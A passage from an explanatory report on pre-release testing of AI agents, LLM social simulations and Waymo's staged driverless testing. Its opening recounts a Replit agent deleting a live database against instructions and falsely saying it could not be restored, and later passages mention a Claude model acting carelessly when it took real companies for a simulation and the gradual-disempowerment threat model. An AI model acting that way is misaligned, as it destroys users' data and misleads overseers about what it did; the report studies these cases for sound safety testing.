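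The agent could do this because the app used one database for both development and live data. Lemkin's team had never imagined this and thought it was experimenting in a safe environment. The team had no sandbox, only an instruction that the agent did not follow.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, which was false, and he recovered the data himself. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. A snapshot is useless to someone who believes it doesn't exist, so an operator should find out how to restore a system before an agent starts work, and should not rely on the agent to explain how.

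Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the two kinds of database automatically. Replit also improved its restore function. The database company Neon says Replit's restore points used Neon's copy-on-write branches, which typically let a user return to any moment in the previous seven days. A mistake that nobody notices for a month may therefore be permanent.

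According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. A customer can also test changes on a temporary copy of the live system. The agent's changes can still reach the live database, because it has to change when the app does. If the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes it from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the customer's approval, but this protects the data only if the customer understands what the change will delete.

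### What a snapshot cannot restore

Lemkin could recover his data because it was in a system that kept old versions. Many of an agent's actions affect things outside any such system, as OpenAI's public contest entry did.

| Action on a live system | What the operator can restore | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting customer records | The records as of the last snapshot | Orders lost since then, and trust |
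| Sending an email | The sender's own mailbox | The recipient has read it |
| Paying a supplier | The money, if the supplier refunds it | Fees, delays and goods already on their way |
| Leaking a password | Security, by changing the password | Anything an intruder copied in the meantime |
| Leaking a medical record | Nothing | Strangers know the patient's condition |

Zhu and Cai point out that sending a message or cancelling a booking affects other people, and that physical actions have no general equivalent of a snapshot. For example, restoring a laboratory robot's software to an earlier state doesn't unmix two chemicals the robot has already mixed.

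Even reading can be irreversible. A manager who opens a rival's sealed bid may have to withdraw from the auction, even after deleting the file. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether agents notice this kind of problem, using 60 puzzle worlds in which the agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the necessary change impossible.

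Four of the five models, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of their attempts. A one-sentence reminder attached to every record prevented most of these mistakes, except in the oldest model, GPT-4o mini. Real work seldom involves time travel, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday tasks. But the experiment shows that capable models can treat reading a record as harmless when it isn't. Read-only access prevents an agent from altering data, but not from learning something it should not know.

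### How a resettable world hides irreversible choices

Some agents are more likely to act when the action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one record, then repeated three versions of the test with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one version, four of the 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. In another, three acted 29 to 38 points more often.

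This may be sensible, since people also take more chances when they can undo a mistake. But a developer who tested those agents only with reversible actions would have a poor idea of how cautious they are with irreversible ones. In the remaining version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted also failed to tell the user about the ambiguity in at least half of the runs in which they acted.

Only the tester needs to be able to reset the environment. During a run, a simulated bank can refuse refunds, and a simulated customer can stay angry about an email until the run ends. The agent then has to deal with the consequences of its choices, which the tester can still undo afterward by resetting the environment.

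A simulated run should continue for some time after the agent makes a mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it. If the tester ends the run as soon as the agent pays the wrong supplier, nobody finds out whether the agent would have reported the error, tried to hide it or made a second payment to cover the first.

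The scoring also has to give credit for stopping to ask. If only finished tasks earn points, an agent that asks before deleting a table will score worse than one that guesses correctly. The question must come before the action because, as Zhu and Cai observe, an agent that asks after an irreversible step is only notifying people who can no longer control the outcome.

A simulated bank holds no real money, even if it refuses refunds, and a model that realises this may behave as carelessly as Claude did when it mistook real companies for part of a simulation. At some point, the developer has to let the agent make real decisions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that generates safety tests for agents, proposes doing this in stages. Developers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move some scenarios to test versions of real applications,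 and finally try the agent on limited, monitored real work where a person approves any action with serious consequences.

In that last stage, developers can use the rejected proposals to estimate how often the agent would make mistakes without review. If reviewers reject 3 of an agent's first 1,000 proposed payments, it would probably make about three bad payments per 1,000 without review. The estimate is too low if tired reviewers approve bad payments by mistake, so the developer should also check a sample of the approved ones.

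## Simulated populations as forecasts of social effects

A trial of one agent on limited real work leaves out the effects of millions of people using the same model. To forecast those effects before release, a developer would need a *social simulation*, a computer model of many interacting people. These simulations now often use language models to play the people.

### The same society with and without the model

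The developer builds a population of simulated people and adjusts it until it reproduces real data, such as survey answers or hiring rates (*calibration*). It runs this population once without the new model and once with it. Chance affects every run, so the developer repeats both many times and compares the averages:

effect = average outcome with the model − average outcome without it

The flood of excellent job applications makes a small example. Suppose two people apply for each job, one of them abler than the other, and the employer hires whoever writes the better letter. Without help, the abler applicant writes the better letter 80% of the time. An AI-written letter always beats an unaided one, and between two AI-written letters the employer tosses a coin. If a share a of all applicants uses the assistant, the abler applicant gets the job with probability

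0.8 × (1 − a)² + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − a)²) = 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − a)²

The first term covers pairs in which neither applicant uses the assistant. In all other pairs, the abler applicant has an even chance of being picked. Employers therefore pick the abler person 80% of the time when nobody uses the assistant, 69% when a fifth of applicants do, 57.5% when half do and 50% when everyone does. Three quarters of the decline has occurred by the time half of the applicants use the assistant.

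These figures all depend on assumptions about behaviour, above all that employers will keep trusting letters. A useful forecast needs simulated people who can react in ways nobody specified in advance, and researchers hope to create them with language models.

### From invented forums to interviewed people

*Social Simulacra* (Park, Popowski and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for designers of online communities. Designers usually test an idea on a small group, which doesn't behave like a crowd. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Joon Sung Park says the only other way to test a design was to release it and see what happened, sometimes with serious consequences. The designer gives the tool a community's purpose, its rules and about ten example members. GPT-3, an early language model, expands the examples into 1,000 members and writes their posts and replies, including those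 of trolls. The designer can then add a rule and see whether the trolling decreases.

To test the tool, the team regenerated conversations from 50 Reddit communities founded after GPT-3's release. People who saw a real and a generated conversation side by side picked the wrong one as real in 41% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the generated conversations look real, but not that quarrels break out in them as often as they would among real members.

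*Generative Agents* (2023) gave 25 simulated people memories and let them live in a small virtual town for two simulated days. One of them planned a Valentine's Day party, and the researchers later asked all 25 whether they had heard about it and whom they knew. The share of pairs who knew each other rose from about 17% to 74%, and the simulated people invented only six of their 453 answers about acquaintances. News and friendships spread, as they do in real towns, but the virtual town had no real counterpart, so the researchers could not check whether the speed was realistic.

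Researchers next simulated particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model received each person's full transcript and answered questions as that person. The agents and the people took the same surveys, played the same games for money and went through the same experiments.

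The study's best-known result is that the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, an agent gave the same answer as its person 68.85% of the time. The people took the survey again two weeks later and repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The reported accuracy is the ratio of the two:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

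The agents were therefore wrong on nearly a third of the questions. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the adjusted scale, so the interview added 14 points.

A later revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it each person's survey answers on other topics along with the interview. Agents then matched their people on about 73% of questions, while the people matched their own answers on 80%. The revision also found errors that matter more for forecasting. In five experiments, simulated effects were larger in the experiments that had larger effects on people (a correlation of 0.92), but typically 4.9 times too large. In the games, no version of the agents predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. This is a bad sign for forecasting a new product's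 effects, because they depend more on what people do than on the opinions they report.

The simulated people were also too alike, with answers spread only 87% as widely as real people's. If an attitude follows a bell curve, about 23,000 people in a million lie more than two standard deviations above the average. A simulation with 87% of the spread would put only about 11,000 above that same point. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may begin with unusual people, and a simulation would then tend to underestimate those harms.

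*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) avoids the expense of interviews and uses a model that runs on a laptop. It measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated results to match the real ones. On questions the model had not seen, from surveys of a familiar kind, this share was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a simple statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole. The simulation is better, but much of its accuracy comes from groups within a country mostly answering alike.

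### A copy of a short-video platform

Surveys leave out the way people influence each other. For *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a *digital twin*, a running virtual copy, of a service like TikTok. It has four parts:

- The user part holds the simulated people. Each has a memory and a list of 50 numbers that represents their tastes.
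- The content part describes each video by its features, such as its category, length and hashtags, without storing any images.
- The interaction part decides what happens when a person meets a video. If the opening is weak, the person swipes it away. Otherwise, the viewing time depends on how well the video matches the person's tastes, and the person may then like, share or comment.
- The platform part recommends videos and tracks trends. It shows a new video to about 100 people, then to about 500 if they respond well, and promotes the most successful ones widely.

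These parts form a loop, because what people watch changes both their tastes and the rankings that decide what they see next. An experimenter changes one rule in the platform part and reruns the simulation with everything else the same. Language models write captions and plans, while formulas handle most of the viewing, because calling a model for every swipe would cost too much.

The first experiment tested the effect of the platform giving its creators an AI planner. GPT-4 wrote three-day posting plans for none, a fifth, half or all of the creators, and the others followed a fixed template. Viewing time hardly changed. Creators' income from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6% and was spread slightly more evenly among them. The rise was smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

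In the second experiment, GPT-4 predicted which hashtags were about to become popular, and the platform promoted them early. Average viewing time rose by 1.3%, but views became much more concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all videos or creators share views equally and 1 when one gets them all, rose from 0.89 to 0.96. Zhang and colleagues note the greater inequality but call the overall result a "Pareto improvement", meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. That label does not fit, because some creators lost their audience. A company that looked only at viewing time would have approved this tool, so the experiment shows how a social simulation can reveal a side effect.

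The experiments don't show whether the effect would occur on a real platform, because they compare simulated conditions with each other and not with any platform's records. Zhang and colleagues point out that the twin reproduces a familiar pattern in which a few creators earn most of the money, but they built in much of that inequality by assigning creators to tiers with a few stars at the top. A company could run a stricter check by simulating one of its past rule changes and comparing the forecast with its records of what followed.

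### No release gate so far

No AI developer has publicly made a model's release depend on a simulated population, and nobody seems to have published a proposal to require it. Advocates of these simulations want to use them for designing online communities, changing a platform's rules, researching markets or planning government policy.

A few existing practices come close to using simulated populations to forecast social effects. OpenAI's replays of past conversations can inform a release decision, but Williams and colleagues use them to forecast the model's conduct, not society's response. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) describes another practice. MatrAIx, a project led by Harvard and MIT, has created 8.3 billion artificial personalities, each defined by 1,290 traits, so that companies can try out products on them before launch. In 400 controlled trials, agents kept to their assigned personality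 91.5% of the time. This shows that an agent told to be impatient usually acts impatiently, but not that it acts as real impatient customers do.

The other is a test by Emergence AI, which sells AI agents. The company set up five virtual worlds of ten agents each. Four worlds each used a single company's models, and the fifth used a mixture. Some worlds fell into disorder and others developed stable government. Satya Nitta, the chief executive, says the company needs to know whether its agents will follow their rules in a complex environment. The test checks a product before customers rely on it, but the worlds contain only AI agents, so it does not show how people would respond.

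### Seventy-six points from a change of layout

A developer that wanted such a gate would first have to find out how much the forecast depends on details of the simulation that have nothing to do with society. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The instructions described each agent as a strategic player that wanted as many points as possible. The team wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, all with the same meaning, and ran each version 30 times.

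GPT-5.2 agents given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The same change made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

The team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), repeated the experiment and found that GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0% when the layout changed. This time DeepSeek's cooperation also varied, by up to 7.7 points between layouts. The follow-up also measured how interaction changes the effect. The change of layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents that followed a fixed script, but by 75 points when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, probably because one defection provokes the next.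 With DeepSeek, playing against a copy made the shift smaller. A developer therefore can't test its simulated people one at a time and assume that their errors will average out when they interact.

Comparing runs with and without the new model removes such errors only if they affect both runs equally, which they often won't. With the paragraph, GPT-5.2's agents already cooperate 98.2% of the time, so a product that makes people more cooperative can raise the figure by at most 1.8 points. With the bulleted list, the same product could raise it by up to 77 points, so the two simulations might lead to opposite conclusions about whether the product is useful.

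The team also simulated a social network on which 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss the regulation of AI. In the May paper, GPT-5.2's agents formed stronger echo chambers when they saw ten recommended posts instead of five, and how often they were active made no clear difference. In the October paper, how often they were active mattered, and the number of recommended posts made no clear difference. Since the same team got different answers about which settings matter, a developer should not expect to guess them.

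Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. Their checklist, TRAILS, covers eight choices about the simulated society, such as which model plays the people, what they remember and who meets whom. Another five concern presentation, such as format, wording and the order of instructions. The researcher varies the choices that could affect the conclusion, then reports on a standard card whether the conclusion is robust, holds only under certain conditions, depends on the implementation or remains uncertain. Claims meant to guide policy need the strictest audit, and these would surely include claims used to decide on a release.

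One objection is that audits cost too much. Suppose a developer varies five choices with three options each, in four language models, with and without the product, and runs each combination 30 times. That takes

3⁵ × 4 × 2 × 30 = 58,320 runs

If the developer changes only one choice at a time, it needs 2,640 runs but misses the effects of combinations. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything and advise starting with the choices most closely connected to the claim. More basically, an audit can only show that a result is stable. If all four language models simulate employers inaccurately in the same way, the forecast will pass the audit and still be wrong.

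A developer that wants to release its model could bias the audit by changing the layout until the simulation produces the result it wants. Writing with governments in mind, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. They want a public record of who chose the scenarios and what the simulation leaves out. They also want the people being simulated to be involved from the start, partly because those people may notice a false assumption that the engineers missed.

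### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Some companies already sell forecasts from simulated people. Simile, which Park and some of his fellow researchers founded, is valued at $2 billion, and its competitor Aaru at nearly $1 billion. Huxiu reports that Aaru reproduced a complex survey by the accounting firm EY in one day, with closely matching results. But the EY survey already existed, and reproducing a known result is easier than predicting a new one. Aaru got the 2024 US election wrong.

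Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated voters with ordinary polls in 14 races. The simulated voters missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight), while averages of ordinary polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, though anyone can check the forecasts against the vote count. Elections are also an easy test because, unlike the social effects of a new AI model, they happen regularly, give people a short list of choices and produce a counted result.

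Simulations of society have persuaded people before without being accurate. In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, Recht (2026) describes Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who simulated companies, then cities and finally the whole world. In 1971 Forrester argued that cheap housing, job training and other well-meant programmes were causing American cities to decline. In his model, cheap housing attracted more people than there were jobs, the city became overcrowded, and richer residents stayed away. His world model forecast a collapse by 2071 unless governments quickly curbed population growth and resource use. That model led to the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, which sold 12 million copies.

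Recht counts both forecasts as failures, although the deadline for the second is 45 years away. He suggests that the city model reflected Forrester's politics. He also cites the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that much of the appeal of such models came from their controls. Policymakers who could turn a knob and watch a simulated city recover came to trust the model, much as players get absorbed in a video game. Simulated people who explain their decisions in fluent English may be even more persuasive.

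Forrester argued, reasonably, that everyone who makes policy relies on some model of society, usually a vague one in their head, and that a computer model at least sets out its assumptions for others to criticise. A critic could find the rule about cheap housing in his model and dispute it. Simulations that use a language model largely lose this advantage, because nobody can look up the rule that makes a simulated employer distrust a letter.

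### A world without the release

Calibration shows that a simulation fits past data. A simulation that perfectly reproduces today's hiring rates can still be wrong about how employers will respond to the release of a model with new abilities, because no past case closely resembles it.

Checking the forecast afterwards is also hard. A developer that replays conversations to predict misbehavior can later count how often the released model misbehaved. But a forecast of social effects compares the world with the model to the world without it, and after release nobody can observe the world without it. Luo and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to validating simulations for policy. If hiring gets worse after a release, the cause may be the model or a recession. Releasing in some regions first would give the developer a comparison group, but an imperfect one, because people and software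 cross borders.

A developer could practise on earlier cases, for example by simulating the effect of ChatGPT's release on schools. But a current language model has been trained on text about what happened to schools after 2022, so it could get the answer right from memory. A model trained before ChatGPT would avoid this problem but would be much worse at simulating people.

### When people react to the forecast

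A planet doesn't change its orbit because an astronomer has predicted it, but employers who read that application letters will soon be worthless may switch to practical tests. Suppose the harm would be 30 points if nobody reacted, and every point in the published forecast leads employers to prevent half a point. If the forecast is f, the outcome is

30 − 0.5 × f

If the developer announces a forecast of 30, the outcome is 15. The forecast then looks twice too high, even though 30 is what would have happened without the announcement. Only a forecast of 20 would come true. To find that number, the developer would have to know in advance how strongly people will react to the announcement, and it has even less data on this than on how they will react to the model.

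People also keep adapting to the release. Applicants may learn to make AI-assisted letters look unassisted, and employers may buy software to detect AI. The effect can therefore keep changing for years beyond the first few months that a simulation covers.

Some of the people who react may want to do harm. Luo and colleagues give the example of simulating a crowd at a large event, which helps organisers plan an evacuation but could also help an attacker cause as much disruption as possible. A developer that publishes a detailed simulation so others can check it may also show attackers how to exploit the weaknesses the simulation revealed.

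### Harms that no single release causes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in ability. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. As AI replaces human work, this dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each of these changes makes it harder to use one institution to correct another.

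If this argument is right, a pass/fail test applied to each release separately is badly suited to the danger. Suppose labour's share of income starts at 60%, each of 30 successive models reduces it by one percentage point, and the test blocks only models that reduce it by more than two. All 30 models pass, and labour's share falls to 30%.

Comparing simulated worlds with and without a developer's model can also hide the model's effect. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the two worlds look almost the same. Each company can then truthfully report that its own release makes hardly any difference, even if the models' combined effect is large. Measuring the whole effect would require simulating the entire industry over decades, including the economy, politics and culture. The video platform's twin ran for at most a few hundred steps in its main experiments. In a game between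 two agents, a change of layout produced a difference of 75 points within ten rounds.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slows or institutions resist, people may have time to notice the trend and reverse it. However, the argument about release gates applies to any harm that builds up from many small contributions, as air pollution does, so it doesn't depend on extinction or permanent loss of control.

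### Looking for harms without measuring them

Defenders of social simulation can accept much of this criticism, because many of them never promised exact forecasts. Park and colleagues wrote in 2022 that social simulacra are meant to show designers a wider range of things that could happen, not to predict what will certainly happen. In their study, 16 designers used the tool to plan new communities. One designer, planning a forum on international affairs, saw simulated Russian trolls change the tone of the discussion. Another saw simulated users look for company on a forum meant for announcing events. Experienced designers told the team that they normally waited for trouble before writing rules, but the simulation let them write some rules in advance.

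This is the most convincing use of the method, because a designer can judge whether a simulated problem is plausible without knowing how often it will occur. A developer could use a simulated population for red-teaming. If simulated employers stop reading letters, the developer can ask real employers whether they would do the same, then measure hiring during a limited release. Missing an effect is more serious than exaggerating one, which only leads to unnecessary checking. A simulation will miss some effects if its people are too alike, so finding no harm in a simulation should not count as evidence that a model is safe to release.

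Others expect the forecasts to improve. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that most studies have used only a small fraction of the available ways to increase accuracy. The revised study of 1,052 people supports this. Giving the agents interviews and survey answers, instead of only demographic facts, removed about half of the typical distortion, and training a smaller model on the participants' answers removed about 69%. Neither method made the agents' choices in the money games more realistic. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

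## Automated vehicles from simulator to public road

Developers of driverless cars have tested in stages for many years, and they can check their tests against real results because police and regulators record crashes whether or not a person was driving. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it publishes its crash records and mileage. A developer can't easily check a forecast of a new AI model's social effects against what happens later.

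### Seven stages

Developers start with tests that can't hurt anyone, then replace the artificial parts one by one with real ones. Singh and colleagues describe such a sequence for physical systems in general, but theirs goes straight from hardware tests to a supervised field trial. Car developers commonly add closed-track tests between those two stages, and a taxi company eventually removes the driver.

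| Stage | Assumption it drops | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | None yet | None to people |
| Pure simulation | The car's decisions don't affect what happens next | Errors in the simulator mislead the developer |
| Real software in a simulated world | The finished software works like the research version | The software may reach real networks |
| Real hardware in the loop | Computers, sensors and brakes respond as modelled | Moving parts can cause damage |
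| Closed track | Tyres and road surface behave as modelled | The car can injure staff |
| Supervised public road | Other road users behave as expected | The car can injure strangers |
| Driverless service | A trained driver will correct mistakes | Nobody in the car can take over |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A developer can run the software on recorded camera footage and check whether it detects her. But if the software outputs a command to brake, the footage continues unchanged, so the developer can't tell whether braking would have worked. In a simulator, the car slows down and the scene changes accordingly.

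When testing moves from software to hardware, a late command that would only have spoiled a simulation can move a real motor. Singh and colleagues therefore want an emergency stop that works independently of the driving software. A stop command isn't independent if it waits in the same blocked queue as the driving commands.

Even the last stage keeps some human help. When a Waymo car meets something confusing, it can ask a remote worker for information.

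### The gap between simulator and road

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated drive and the same drive in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes two ways it can make a test misleading. A simulator that is easier than the road hides failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that never happen on the road, in which case engineers waste time on faults the car doesn't have.

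False confidence can come from errors that look too small to matter. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a stopping distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) and a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead. The simulator assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, so the car stops after about 10 metres. On the real street, the car's computer is busy and needs 0.3 seconds, and the damp road allows braking at only 6.5 metres per second squared. With either change alone, the car would still stop in time, after 11.2 metres with the slower reaction or 11.9 metres with the weaker braking. With both, it needs 13 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 8 miles per hour.

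A developer who had checked the timing and the brakes separately might have accepted both errors. The first technical challenge Singh and colleagues list is that good evidence about each part of a system doesn't add up to good evidence about the whole.

Mixing real and simulated parts narrows the gap between simulation and real driving. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared three kinds of artificial test with real driving. Pure software simulation underestimated how much real drives vary, because its physics was too ideal. The second kind used a real vehicle, which made the car's movements more realistic, but its simulated sensor data lacked noise and changes in light. In the third kind, called mixed reality, a real car drives with real sensors while software adds virtual obstacles to the sensor data. Only mixed reality reproduced the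 failures that occurred in real driving. It is also much safer than a fully real test, because the car can't hit a virtual pedestrian.

### How Waymo builds its simulated roads

A recording stops being useful once the simulated car does something the real car didn't, because no camera filmed the street from the new position. OpenAI had the same problem when a new model ran a test that wasn't in the recorded coding session. Rare events are another problem. TTNews quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that the data a company collects on the road limits its traditional simulators.

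In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates the missing views. It is a neural network built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive virtual worlds. (It is not a "world model" in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues.) It produces both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. In one example, a car drives the wrong way towards the Waymo vehicle. The simulation first follows a real event, then switches to generated images as the Waymo vehicle gets out of the way.

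Engineers can change a simulated scene by writing a request, altering the driving inputs or rearranging the layout, according to *Waymo self-driving simulation capability*, an online copy of the announcement. They can also create scenes that no Waymo car has encountered. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) gives the example of snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and reports that Waymo's software has driven billions of virtual miles.

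Simulated scenes of rare conditions, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, are the hardest to check because there may be no recording to compare them with. For an ordinary street, a developer can hide the end of a recording, let the simulator generate it, and compare the two. Singh and colleagues warn that generated images can look right while the physics is wrong, for instance when objects touch, and the developers of Cosmos, another such system, report inaccuracies of this kind. A simulated snowy bridge can therefore look convincing even if the tyres don't slide as real ones would.

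The best general way to measure a simulator's realism is to run the same tasks in the simulator and in reality. Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a method for robot arms that checks whether simulated trials rank control programs in the same order as real trials. Suppose two versions of a car's software fail in 1% and 2% of simulated drives, but in 3% and 6% of real ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, so the developer can use it to choose between them. But it is unreliable for checking whether either version meets a 2% limit on failures, because both meet the limit in the simulator but exceed it on the road.

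Singh and colleagues consider driving software that scores very well in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. If nobody has measured the timing of the real hardware or compared the results with real drives, the high score is only weak evidence that the car is safe in a city, however many simulated scenarios the software has completed.

Waymo also uses simulation to compare its software with human drivers. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver involved. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. A car that doesn't speed or run red lights never starts many of these conflicts, so the second result is a better test of skill, though it depends on how accurately Waymo reconstructed the other car. Before release,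 Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road, which is a harder standard than the average driver.

### The school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said the corrected software had been running on all its cars since 17 November.

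On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record, an online registry that cites NHTSA, reports that most of the known incidents happened after the correction. This shows that the problem continued, though the new software may still have helped, since Waymo was driving many more miles by then.

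The tests may have left out some detail of how buses stop in real traffic, or the scoring may have counted collisions but not broken rules. The difficulty of simulating rare events is a poor explanation, because school buses are common and a simulator can put one on any street.

Crash statistics did not reveal the problem either. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with the buses, and Waymo's figures for Austin and Atlanta show no crashes with serious injuries. A car can repeatedly break a rule that protects children before anyone gets hurt, so a developer has to count violations and near misses as well as crashes.

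### The 275 million miles

In principle, a developer could skip the simulator and drive on public roads until the vehicle's safety record is convincing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles that would take, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for a confidence level C is

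n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, C is 0.95. R is 1 − 0.0000000109, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation again uses the rule of three, counting each mile as a trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

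Those 275 million miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Some other claims need more driving, but claims about less severe events need much less.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
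| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect the difference in deaths, the 100 cars would have to drive for about 500 years. A smaller improvement is even harder to detect, and if the cars were 5% safer, the developer would need 215 billion miles.

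Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended using simulation and other methods alongside road tests, but expected some uncertainty to remain even then. They therefore proposed pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### Waymo's record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. That doesn't complete the RAND test, which requires a record without deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the distance too short. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The national rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's published comparison covers cars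 on city streets.

Quartz (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles in the last row.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about three, compared with about 58 for human drivers). The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

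Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the calculation. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

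The results varied by city. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers, but the difference was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often. The IIHS researchers also had to judge from short descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. But people fail to report about half of their crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, so Waymo's real advantage may be larger than the study found.

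Together, the two sources are convincing evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do where the cars operate. They provide little evidence about other places, because Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, its cities get hardly any snow, and its cars use only streets the company has mapped in advance.

The crash record also combines many versions of the software. If a new version were worse than the old one, its first million miles would hardly change the total. Waymo therefore tests each new version against a set of requirements and writes a safety case before release, and doesn't use the crash record to approve it. The record shows afterwards whether those decisions were sound, much as OpenAI's check after release does for the results from its replayed conversations.

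### What regulators accept

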